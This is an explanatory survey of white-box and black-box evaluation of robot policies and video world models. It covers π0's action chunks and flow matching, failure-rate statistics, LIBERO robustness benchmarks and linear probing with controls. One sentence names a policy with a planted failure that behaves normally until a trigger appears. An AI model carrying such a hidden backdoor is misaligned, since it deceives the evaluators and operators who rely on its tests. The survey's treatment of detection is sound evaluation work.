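# White-box and black-box evaluation of robot and physical-AI models

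## Robot policies, world models and the two ways of evaluating them

A robot policy is a trained neural network that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own joints and usually a written instruction into motor commands. Engineers mostly evaluate policies by having the robot attempt a task many times and counting the successes. This is behavioural, or black-box, testing, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. To produce each command, the network also computes millions of intermediate numbers, which anyone who has its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input) can record or change. White-box evaluation uses these intermediate numbers. It takes more effort and requires more access than black-box testing, so it is worth doing only if it finds failures that trials miss or finds failures sooner.

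### One control step, from image to motor command

Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start from a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The model learns to imitate these demonstrations by assigning higher probability to the commands that followed each set of camera images and joint sensor readings.

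*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) opens with the example of a simple pick-and-place task in which a robot arm has to put the alphabet soup into a basket. We can use π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, as the policy for this task. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's design in enough detail to follow a single control step.

The step begins with two or three camera images, the instruction and the current joint angles. An image encoder cuts each image into patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The pieces of the instruction become vectors of the same length. Each vector occupies one slot, called a token, in a sequence.

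The tokens then pass through the 18 layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens, so that an image patch showing the soup can receive information from the word "soup". The rest of the layer transforms each token separately. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is an activation, and in the vision-language part of π0 it holds 2,048 numbers per token. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what these numbers encode, so researchers have to run experiments to find out.

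The network outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future motor commands. A π0 chunk holds 50 commands. An arm that takes 20 commands a second carries out the first 16, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the network computes a new chunk from fresh images. Robots that take 50 commands a second carry out 25 and replan every half second. The robot moves without visual feedback between updates. If the soup slips just after a chunk begins, the network's activations cannot reflect the slip until the next images arrive, which limits how fast any alarm based on them can react. A rollout is a complete run of these steps, from the first image to success or time-out.

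The successor model, π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), adds a step in which it writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate". It then computes the action chunk from that text and the observation, so the original instruction affects the commands only through the subtask. A wrong subtask can therefore produce smooth, competent motion towards the wrong goal, and an evaluator who logs the text can tell this apart from a clumsy grasp.

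### The action expert and denoising

π0 has a second, smaller set of weights for producing motor commands, the action expert. It has about 300 million parameters, next to 3 billion in the vision-language model. Image and instruction tokens go through the large set of weights, while joint angles and commands go through the small one. The two sets meet only in attention, and the traffic runs one way: command tokens can read from image and instruction tokens, but not the reverse. Whatever the policy computes about the soup from its images has to cross that bridge to reach the arm. For an evaluator the split is convenient, because it allows experiments on each side separately.

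The action expert produces its chunk by denoising, which means starting from random numbers and refining them, step by step, into a usable output. Diffusion and flow matching are two closely related recipes for this, and π0 uses flow matching. In training, the developers take a real action chunk $A$ from a demonstration, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size and mix the two:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

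Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure action). The network receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the observation, and learns to output the direction that leads from the noise to the action, $A - \epsilon$. (The paper prints this target with the opposite sign, which does not fit its own update rule.) To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of size 0.1, where $v$ is the network's output:

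$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,v$$

Suppose one number in the chunk should be 0.8 and its random starting value is −0.2. An ideal network would output 1.0 at every step, and each of the ten steps would add a tenth of that output, moving the value from −0.2 to 0.8. A real network's outputs vary from step to step because the noisy chunk is compatible with many motions early on. Black and colleagues timed the whole computation for π0 at 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, including 27 milliseconds for the ten denoising steps.

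Denoising affects both black-box and white-box evaluation. The same images with different starting noise can produce different action chunks, so an evaluator can sample several and measure how much they differ without access to the model's internals. Each activation in the action expert belongs to a particular denoising step as well as to a layer and a token, so a white-box evaluator has more activations to choose from and can more easily choose the wrong ones. Not all VLAs use denoising. Early ones output commands as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words, and OpenVLA-OFT, which Grant and colleagues also examined, outputs continuous commands directly.

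### World models

A policy outputs commands, while a world model represents or predicts how a scene changes. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned system whose internal representations capture reusable structure in an environment to support prediction, imagination or planning. This definition covers networks with quite different outputs.

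Video encoders take in a clip and return vectors rather than pictures. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the main example. Meta cuts video into patches that extend over space and time, hides some of them, and trains the network to predict the vectors, rather than the pixels, of hidden or future patches. Encoders are the easiest world models to study from inside because one pass over a clip produces one stable set of activations at each layer. Joseph and colleagues chose them for this reason over diffusion-based generators, whose computation is spread across many denoising steps.

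Video generators such as Alibaba's Wan and NVIDIA's Cosmos generate a whole clip by denoising, guided by a text prompt or some starting frames. Anyone watching can see their mistakes, such as a cup passing through a table or a ball that goes behind a box and never comes out. Finding out whether the network nonetheless computed something correct about the cup requires examining its activations.

DreamerV3 and DIAMOND also take actions as input and predict what would follow if an agent took them. DreamerV3 predicts a compact internal state and the expected reward, while DIAMOND generates the next video frame by diffusion. Both systems mainly use their predictions to train a policy inside imagined rollouts, although researchers usually classify such models under planning. Each prediction in a rollout feeds the next, so small errors can accumulate.

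The distinction between policies and world models has become less clear during 2026. Several of the newest robot models are "world action models", which predict future video and motor commands together.

### What each kind of access lets an evaluator record

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define levels of access for outside examiners in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets the examiner design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients (which measure how a small change in any internal number would change the output) and the ability to train the model further. They call anything in between grey-box, and they argue that serious audits need more than black-box access. In robotics, the most important distinction is whether an evaluation uses internal quantities at all. An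 alarm that reads a single layer is white-box in this looser sense, even if its user cannot copy the weights.

Black-box records of a robot run include the images, the joint angles, every command in every chunk, the path of the arm and the final state of the table. White-box records are far larger. For an arm with six joints and a gripper, one chunk of 50 commands contains 350 numbers. In π0, the action expert's activations for such a chunk contain about 9.2 million (50 command tokens × 18 layers × 1,024 numbers per activation × 10 denoising steps). Most of these are presumably redundant or irrelevant to any given failure. White-box access also lets the evaluator overwrite an activation in the middle of a run and watch what the arm does. Probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders all use white-box access.

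Outsiders need published weights to do any of this, and they have a reasonably good selection. Physical Intelligence has released π0 and π0.5. Runway published Praxis-1, a world action model with 27 billion parameters, in November 2026 under a licence that permits commercial use, according to *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (Runway, 2026). Black Forest Labs released the 7-billion-parameter model described in *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) with open weights in September, and Xiaomi open-sourced a robot model in August, according to *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (TechNode, 2026). *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists the world model Cosmos 3.5 as open. NVIDIA also describes its new robot model, GR00T 2, as open in *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), but *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots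 en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in mid-November that the weights would follow in December and had no licence yet.

Other leading models are not openly released. Google DeepMind introduced its most capable VLA in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*) and does not include the Gemini Robotics family in its list of open models. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a hosted service for the company's latest models, in which customers upload data, fine-tune a model on the company's machines and run it through a gateway. Customers can test the commands the model produces but have no evident way to read its activations. A host can, however, run an outsider's analysis on its own servers without handing over the weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

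Published weights don't guarantee that researchers study the best models. Much of the interpretability work on VLAs uses π0.5, a model from 2025. In Runway's comparison on RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of episodes and Praxis-1 in 46.2%. Findings about the older model may not carry over to the newer one, which has a different design.

### LIBERO, success rate and ROC-AUC

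Most of the experiments on robot policies run in simulation, very often in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Grant and colleagues use four of its suites, with ten tasks in each. In the Goal suite, for example, the objects and their layout stay the same while the instruction changes, so the robot might have to open a drawer in one task and move a bowl in another. The simulator automatically checks whether the final state meets the goal.

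The success rate is the share of rollouts that pass this check. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 on the Goal suite 25 times per task, 250 rollouts in all, and it succeeded in 233 (93.2%). That is far above the 28.0% on RoboLab-120. A success rate depends on the tasks and on the model's training, and policies that score above 90% on LIBERO have usually been fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations.

Researchers use success rates to evaluate policies and commonly use ROC-AUC to evaluate failure detectors, which give each rollout a score meant to be higher when the rollout is going to fail. ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failed rollouts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The detector correctly ranks five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, missing only the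 pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so its ROC-AUC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because ROC-AUC measures only ranking, someone still has to choose the score at which the robot stops, and that choice determines how many runs it interrupts that would have succeeded.

### Three jobs for internal evidence

A robot policy that had been correctly placing soup in a basket dropped the soup on the floor when Grant and colleagues moved the basket five centimetres to the left. Evidence from inside the policy could help here in three ways, some much harder than others.

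White-box evaluation could detect a failure as it develops. While the arm is still carrying the soup, a detector that reads the model's activations gives an unusually high score, early enough for someone to stop the robot. ROC-AUC is a suitable metric for this detector, provided the score comes before the soup falls. The detector doesn't have to explain what went wrong, but it does have to outperform a simpler detector that reads only the motor commands to justify using the model's activations.

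White-box evaluation could explain a failure already seen. If a robot arm drops a tin of soup, an evaluator looks for the internal quantity that sent the arm to the wrong place. The evaluator has to change the suspected quantity and show that the arm then goes somewhere else, because many activations will differ between a good run and a bad one without causing the failure. A successful explanation links the single dropped tin to a failure mode, which is a recurring way of failing with a common cause, and the cause suggests what to repair.

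Or it could predict a failure that nobody has yet observed. For example, an evaluator finds signs in the activations that the policy relies on the basket's usual position, predicts that the policy will fail if the basket is moved, and then runs the trial. This is the hardest job, because the forecast names a condition in advance and can turn out wrong. It is also easy to credit a method with this ability too early. A detector trained on past failures may score well on new rollouts of the same tasks, but those rollouts fail in ways its training examples already contained. The evaluator would have to predict the basket failure without having seen an example of it.

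## What behavioural tests can and cannot establish

### How much a clean record proves

A robot that puts the soup in the basket 50 times in a row may still have a failure rate of several per cent. Even a policy that fails in 2% of attempts has a 36% chance of getting through 50 trials without a mistake. To see how high the failure rate could be, let $p$ be the chance of failure in each trial and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. This chance shrinks as $p$ grows, and it reaches 5% when

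$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 50 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 6% with 95% confidence, and 300 put it below 1%. As Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record with no failures would occur at most 5% of the time. This differs from a 95% probability that the policy is safe enough. That probability would also depend on what the evaluator knew before the trials.

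The rule requires a lot of testing when failures are rare and serious. Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, according to a widely cited RAND Corporation estimate reported by Zhao and colleagues. Google once presented 1.4 million miles of road testing to the US Congress. Even with no deaths, that distance would only show that the fatality rate is below about 2 per million miles, which is roughly 200 times the human rate.

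Knowledge from outside the road tests can raise or lower the required mileage. Zhao and colleagues calculated that an evaluator who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. In principle, evidence from inside a robot policy could provide this kind of prior confidence and reduce the number of trials needed. But Zhao and colleagues had in mind simple safety subsystems with designs that engineers can verify, such as one that stops the car. They noted that engineers had no comparable way to prove the design of the learned parts correct.

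Robot arms fail far more often than cars kill people, so their evaluators usually estimate a success rate rather than bound a rare failure. If a policy succeeds in a share $p$ of $n$ trials, the 95% interval extends roughly this far on each side:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the RoboLab-120 benchmark, shows how the number of trials affects uncertainty on individual tasks. With 10 trials, the interval around a policy's success rate is about ±30 percentage points if it succeeds half the time and ±19 points if it succeeds 90% of the time. With 100 trials, these shrink to about ±10 and ±6. A policy that succeeds in six of ten trials may therefore be no better than one that succeeds in four.

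Yang and colleagues ran 10 trials of each of their 120 tasks. That is enough for a fairly precise overall score, but not for claims about single tasks. They recommend at least 100 trials per task for such claims, or for distinguishing policies that differ by less than 10 points. This would mean 12,000 rollouts per policy, which would take 200 hours on a real arm at one minute per rollout.

### Conditions multiply, and software changes

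These figures describe only the conditions tested. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the VLA ABot-M0 that succeeded in all 500 of its rollouts on LIBERO's Object suite. By the rule of three, its failure rate there is below about 0.6%. They then ran the same weights on variants of these tasks with, for example, a different camera position or starting pose, and the policy failed in 418 of 2,518 rollouts, or 16.6%. The two results are consistent because the second set of trials sampled conditions that the first left out.

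The number of possible conditions grows quickly. Ten settings each of lighting, camera position, object layout, instruction wording and the arm's starting pose make 100,000 combinations for a single task. Testing each combination 100 times would take 10 million rollouts, or 19 years at a minute per rollout.

Evaluators could skip most of these combinations if they could predict the effect of several changes from the effect of each one alone. Suppose one change lowers success from 100% to 80% and another lowers it to 70%. If the two acted independently, the policy would succeed 56% of the time under both (80% of 70%). *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition, and consistently found lower success rates than would be expected if the changes acted independently.

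On a real arm running π0, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, found that the losses from separate changes roughly add up. In the example, that would leave 50%. The two findings are compatible, since 50% is also below 56%. They suggest that an evaluator can make a rough forecast for combined changes from single ones, but should subtract the losses rather than multiply the success rates. (Liao and colleagues measured progress on the task rather than success, and studied only three kinds of change.)

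Updating a system's software weakens the evidence from earlier tests. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of making driverless cars a thousand times safer than human drivers, and estimated that testing this on the road would take 30 billion miles. (At 95% confidence, the rule of three would triple that.) They argued that if an engineer then changes a single line of the planning code, the testing has to start again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new kind of failure. They worked at Mobileye and were proposing a mathematical safety model as the alternative to mileage, so they had reason to stress the weaknesses of road testing.

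In practice, old evidence usually keeps some value. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a simple, unchanged safety system prevents most accidents, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while engineers improve the learned parts. They also modelled the trend in how often human drivers had to take over during 51 months of Waymo's tests, and improved their forecasts by correcting for earlier forecasting errors. Such forecasts help engineers plan tests, but a car that needs fewer takeovers is not necessarily safer.

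Retraining a robot policy alters weights that all its tasks share, so test results from before an update may no longer hold. When Liao and colleagues trained π0 on extra demonstrations, its performance dropped at some object positions. A team relying on earlier tests of those positions would have missed the drop.

### Getting more from each trial

Better test design can partly make up for these problems, for example by spreading the work over many laboratories. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared policies in pairs. Each evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, scored their progress and said which was better. The policies ran on remote servers, so their owners did not have to share any weights.

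Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons this way. To check the resulting ranking, they had evaluators run the remaining five policies on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 rollouts. The pairwise ranking matched this exhaustive one more closely than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did, and 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, since the pairwise and exhaustive rankings used the same scenes and tasks. The variety of scenes makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, so RoboArena is better for ranking policies than for finding out why a policy fails.

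*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) instead automated evaluation at a single robot station. One learned model judges from a camera image whether the policy succeeded, and a second policy puts the objects back for the next trial. The station completed about 850 rollouts in 24 hours and needed human help three times. (If a policy completed that many rollouts without failing, that would put its failure rate below about 0.4%.) Across five tasks and six policies, the station's success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run trials.

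The automation introduces its own errors. In a detailed check of 50 trials, three went wrong because the reset failed and the classifier recorded a success. The motors also overheated after about eight hours, which lowered the measured success rate until the team scheduled breaks. AutoEval helps more with the number of trials than with the range of conditions tested, since it does not vary lighting, camera angle or table texture.

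An evaluator can also use earlier results to choose the next trial. Liao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts how far a policy will get in each untried arrangement and how uncertain that prediction is. The evaluator runs the policy in the arrangement that should reduce the uncertainty most, updates the model and repeats. To test the method, they needed the true result for every arrangement, so they fine-tuned π0 on three tabletop tasks and ran it in every arrangement the arm could reach, out of all combinations of 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. This took 2,331 real trials of about a minute each.

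They then replayed the records to see what an evaluator limited to 100 trials would have learned. Active selection typically matched the best accuracy of random selection with 20 to 40 fewer trials. That reduction is useful, but small compared with how quickly the number of conditions multiplies. It also applies only to factors the evaluator has listed. If lighting is not on the list, the statistical model cannot select a trial with different lighting.

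Simulation makes trials easier to run, but the results are useful only if policies perform in the simulator as they would in the real world. So far, the evidence that simulators rank policies correctly is encouraging. Yang and colleagues found that the four policies scored on both RoboLab and RoboArena ranked in the same order on each, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator built to match real hardware in appearance and arm movement, and its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with real-robot scores. When the company used the simulator to test policies in conditions that differed from their training data, the strongest policy's success rate dropped from 53.9% to 34.3%.

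Simulated results can correlate well with real ones across several policies and still be far off for one of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave the theoretical reason: a simulator may be accurate for the policy used to validate it and wrong for another that does something it does not model. Zhou and colleagues found an example when comparing AutoEval with SIMPLER, a simulator built to look like real scenes. An open reproduction of π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink in simulation but did it well on the real robot.

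A simulator is harder to validate when it is a learned world model, because the evaluator has to establish that it predicts the consequences of bad actions as well as good ones and stays accurate over a whole rollout.

### Moved objects and ignored instructions

Changing the test scenes has revealed some of the clearest failure modes in current robot policies. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in LIBERO, whose test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. It tests OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on new variants with different objects, positions, wording, tasks or surroundings, using 50 rollouts per task.

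Policies that had scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to near zero when objects moved. π0.5 did best, succeeding in 38% of rollouts on the Goal suite, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. In a separate test that moved objects by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding altogether just beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4.

The arm's movements were as informative as the scores. In one task the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the experimenters replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still picked up the salad dressing, with nearly the same movement. All three observations fit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the policies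 had largely memorised movements from their training data.

This failure mode may not affect every VLA. Yang and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 trained on recordings of real robots rather than LIBERO demonstrations. On two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl, it succeeded in 95% of rollouts when they varied object positions within 20 centimetres, and in 62.5% within 30 centimetres. The variety of the training data probably explains much of the difference from LIBERO-trained models, although the tasks also differed.

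Fei and colleagues took the same approach on a larger scale, with a benchmark of 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks covering seven factors. They also retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes to see how much of the weakness would disappear. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues added a score for ABot-M0 without extra training on varied scenes. The table gives success rates in per cent, from Fei and colleagues for the first three policies and Ma and colleagues for the last.

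| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard LIBERO) | 94.2 | 97.6 | not reported | 96.8 |
| Camera position | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 65.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 60.8 |
| Instruction wording | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
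| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| All variants | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Retraining nearly removed the sensitivity to camera position but did little to reduce sensitivity to the starting pose. ABot-M0 reached about the same total without such retraining, so newer models have become more robust. However, ABot-M0 still failed in about two of every five rollouts with a changed starting pose. With some 1,500 rollouts in that category, this figure is accurate to within about 2.5 points. The results for any single variant are unreliable, because Ma and colleagues ran each one only once.

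OpenVLA-OFT scores fairly well on reworded instructions in the table, but mainly because it ignores the instructions. Fei and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction blank. Success hardly changed on the Object suite and fell badly only on the suite of long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero and the arm still tended to go for the original object.

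A similar test showed why some policies tolerated changes in lighting. When all camera images were blacked out, success rates collapsed. When only the main camera was blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts, which shows that they could get much of the information they needed from the wrist camera.

These experiments identified recurring failures, the conditions that trigger them and some of the inputs the policies rely on, without examining activations. White-box methods therefore have to improve on these tests, not just on a success rate. But in each case the experimenters first had to think of the change that would expose the problem, such as removing the bottle or deleting the instruction.

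### Equal scores from different policies

Two policies can have the same success rate but work differently. One might find a basket in the camera image and move towards it, while another reaches for where the basket stood during training. Their scores will be the same as long as nobody moves the basket.

*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes two examples from earlier research on control. In one, a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although such abrupt commands can damage real hardware. In the other, researchers compared learned walking policies with simple oscillators that produce a fixed rhythm and use no sensor input. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks and kept working under sensor noise, which made the learned policies perform much worse.

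Inspecting the commands was enough to find the differences in the first case, and disturbing the sensors was enough in the second, so neither case required looking inside the controllers. Cherep and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely test AI agents this way, by examining and perturbing the process that leads to an outcome. They write mainly about agents built on language models, but the argument applies equally well to robots and shows that behavioural testing involves more than counting successes.

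Robot evaluators have started to record how a robot performs a task as well as whether it succeeds. RoboLab automatically logs events such as collisions, dropped objects and grasps of the wrong object. In one rollout that counted as a success, the robot had also put an orange in the bin, where it did not belong. RoboLab also gives partial credit for completed steps. On the most complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 13.5% of rollouts but earned 44% of the available credit, so it often failed late in the task rather than at the start. In RoboArena, evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently.

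Richer behavioural tests can separate two policies only if the policies act differently in a condition the evaluator tries. This is a serious limitation when that condition is hard to guess. The extreme case is a policy with a planted failure, which behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

A behavioural test can identify the conditions under which a policy fails, but it may not reveal the cause. If a robot arm reaches for the old position of a bottle that has moved, the vision-language part of the policy may have failed to register the new position, or it may have registered it and the action expert ignored it. The arm makes the same mistake in both cases, but fixing the first fault requires better perception, while fixing the second requires training the action expert to use what the rest of the model has computed. Evaluators can test which explanation is right with activation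 patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another.

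## Probes: reading physical variables from activations

If a robot arm reaches for a bottle's old position after the bottle has moved, an evaluator can check whether the policy's activations contain the new position before changing the model's internals. The evaluator places the bottle at many known positions, records the activations each time, and fits a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts the position from the activations. A quantity is decodable at a layer if a probe can predict it from that layer's activations in episodes not used to fit the probe.

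### How to fit a probe

The evaluator needs activations paired with known values of the variable. Simulators provide exact positions, speeds and joint angles, but on a real robot someone has to measure them. The label can be anything that varies between recordings, including whether the rollout eventually fails. A probe trained on that label can be used to warn of failure.

Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer and compare the scores. Each layer has a vector for each of hundreds of tokens, so they often average these into one vector, which is called mean pooling. Averaging makes probes quick to fit but can lose information about where things are in the image. Probes on single image patches avoid this.

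A common way to fit a linear probe is ridge regression. If $x_i$ is the activation for example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, the evaluator looks for the weights $W$ and offset $b$ that solve

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W^{\top}x_i+b-y_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error and the second penalises large weights. With the activations as rows of a matrix $X$, the labels as rows of $Y$, and both shifted to have a mean of zero, the solution is

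$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

The penalty matters because each activation contains many numbers and examples are often few. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5 in simulation with 60 combinations of scene and instruction. Each activation had about 2,000 numbers, so a linear map without a penalty could match almost any 60 labels exactly, including random ones. They chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the probe on four fifths of the training data and scoring it on the remaining fifth.

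For a quantity such as position, the usual score on held-out data is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A high $R^2$ can still leave errors that matter to a robot. If bottle positions have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an $R^2$ of 0.95 means a typical error of about 2.2 centimetres, which may be enough to miss a grasp. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports probe errors in centimetres and degrees, which makes them easier to judge.

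### Controls against misleading scores

Neighbouring frames of a recording are nearly identical. If an evaluator splits frames randomly between the training and test sets, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set with nearly the same label, and the probe can score well by matching copies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split frames this way in an early version of their tests for *Frozen in a Frame*, on world models that encode one video frame at a time, and their probe appeared to predict velocity with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. When they held out whole episodes instead, velocity probes on four released versions of the world model LeWM did no better than chance, while position probes still scored 0.94 to 0.98.

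The 0.86 could not have been real, because a sharp still image shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. Two scenes with the ball in the same place and opposite velocities produce the same activation, so no probe can tell them apart. A probe could predict velocity from such an image only if position happened to predict velocity, for example because the ball always rolled left from a certain spot. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by predicting velocity from the true positions alone, which gave an $R^2$ of at most 0.08.

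Splitting by episode is now a common precaution. *FLINT* (2026) splits driving data this way. *MotionMEM* (2026) divides a robot policy's episodes into five groups and makes predictions for each group with a probe fitted on the other four, choosing $\lambda$ using only the training episodes.

A probe can still score well on new episodes by memorising scenes. In LIBERO, where objects barely move between episodes, a probe could identify the task and output the bottle's usual position. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this problem in language models. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. They compared accuracy on this control task with accuracy on the real one, and found a larger gap for linear probes than for small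 neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting such random labels is a trivial task, unlike real language, and that a pure memoriser does it best. The objection matters less for robots, because the evaluator wants to detect memorisation. In a robot version, the evaluator could give each scene an arbitrary number and check whether the probe predicts that number as well as it predicts the bottle's position.

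A probe's high score may also have little to do with what the network learned. *RigidBench* (2026) reset the transformer in the video generator Wan to random weights and found that a linear probe could still predict object positions with an $R^2$ of 0.388. A small neural network used as the probe reached 0.769. Random layers mix their inputs but preserve much of the information, and a wide layer provides many different mixtures that the probe can combine. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found in a simulation that random features from a layer 1,024 units wide were as decodable as those of a trained network.

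*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) compared a network trained on fluid motion with several controls. The trained network beat an untrained one on three quantities, but two controls that had not been trained on real physics matched or beat it. Outperforming an untrained network may therefore not be enough to show that a network has learned physics.

The last control is to fit a similar probe to the model's own input, as *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) does for video generators. This is especially important for robots. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) predicted the gripper's position from the activations of four VLAs with an $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00. But π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 can take readings of the arm's position as input, so finding the position in their activations is unsurprising. The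 result for OpenVLA is more informative, because it receives only a camera image and an instruction. Even so, some of OpenVLA's score could come from leakage, because Buurmeijer and colleagues do not say whether the 10% of the data they held out consisted of whole episodes.

### Physics inside video encoders

Joseph and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of two families of video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Unlike V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches.

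The first task was to distinguish possible from impossible events in matched pairs of videos from the IntPhys dataset. In the impossible versions, an object vanishes or appears from nowhere, a cube turns into a cone, or a moving object abruptly reverses. The two videos in a pair are identical until a single "breakpoint", so colour and texture don't indicate which one is impossible.

In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, linear probes scored about 50%, or chance, in the early layers. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not. Joseph and colleagues call the region where accuracy rises the Physics Emergence Zone. They found the same pattern for detecting shuffled frames but not for counting objects or classifying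 images, which suggests that it is related to following events over time rather than to network depth in general.

Later results raise doubts about how general the sharp rise is. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) found a broad plateau instead, with accuracy at 69.8% in the first layer and peaking at 70.1% in layer 5. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), probes on the largest V-JEPA 2 model scored only about 58% on IntPhys2, a later benchmark for the same kind of judgement. Probes on the activations reached 98% accuracy on a four-way classification of appearance, so the probes were working.

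To find out which physical quantities could be read from the activations, Joseph and colleagues simulated a single ball rolling in a straight line. They made 392 videos, each two thirds of a second long, covering eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points, and another 280 in which the ball accelerated. Probes could decode speed from the earliest layers. They could reliably decode direction only from about a third of the way through the network, where possible and impossible events also became distinguishable. Joseph and colleagues did not report results for an untrained network. This omission matters more for speed, which a probe might recover from barely processed video, than for the IntPhys judgement, on which the early layers scored at chance.

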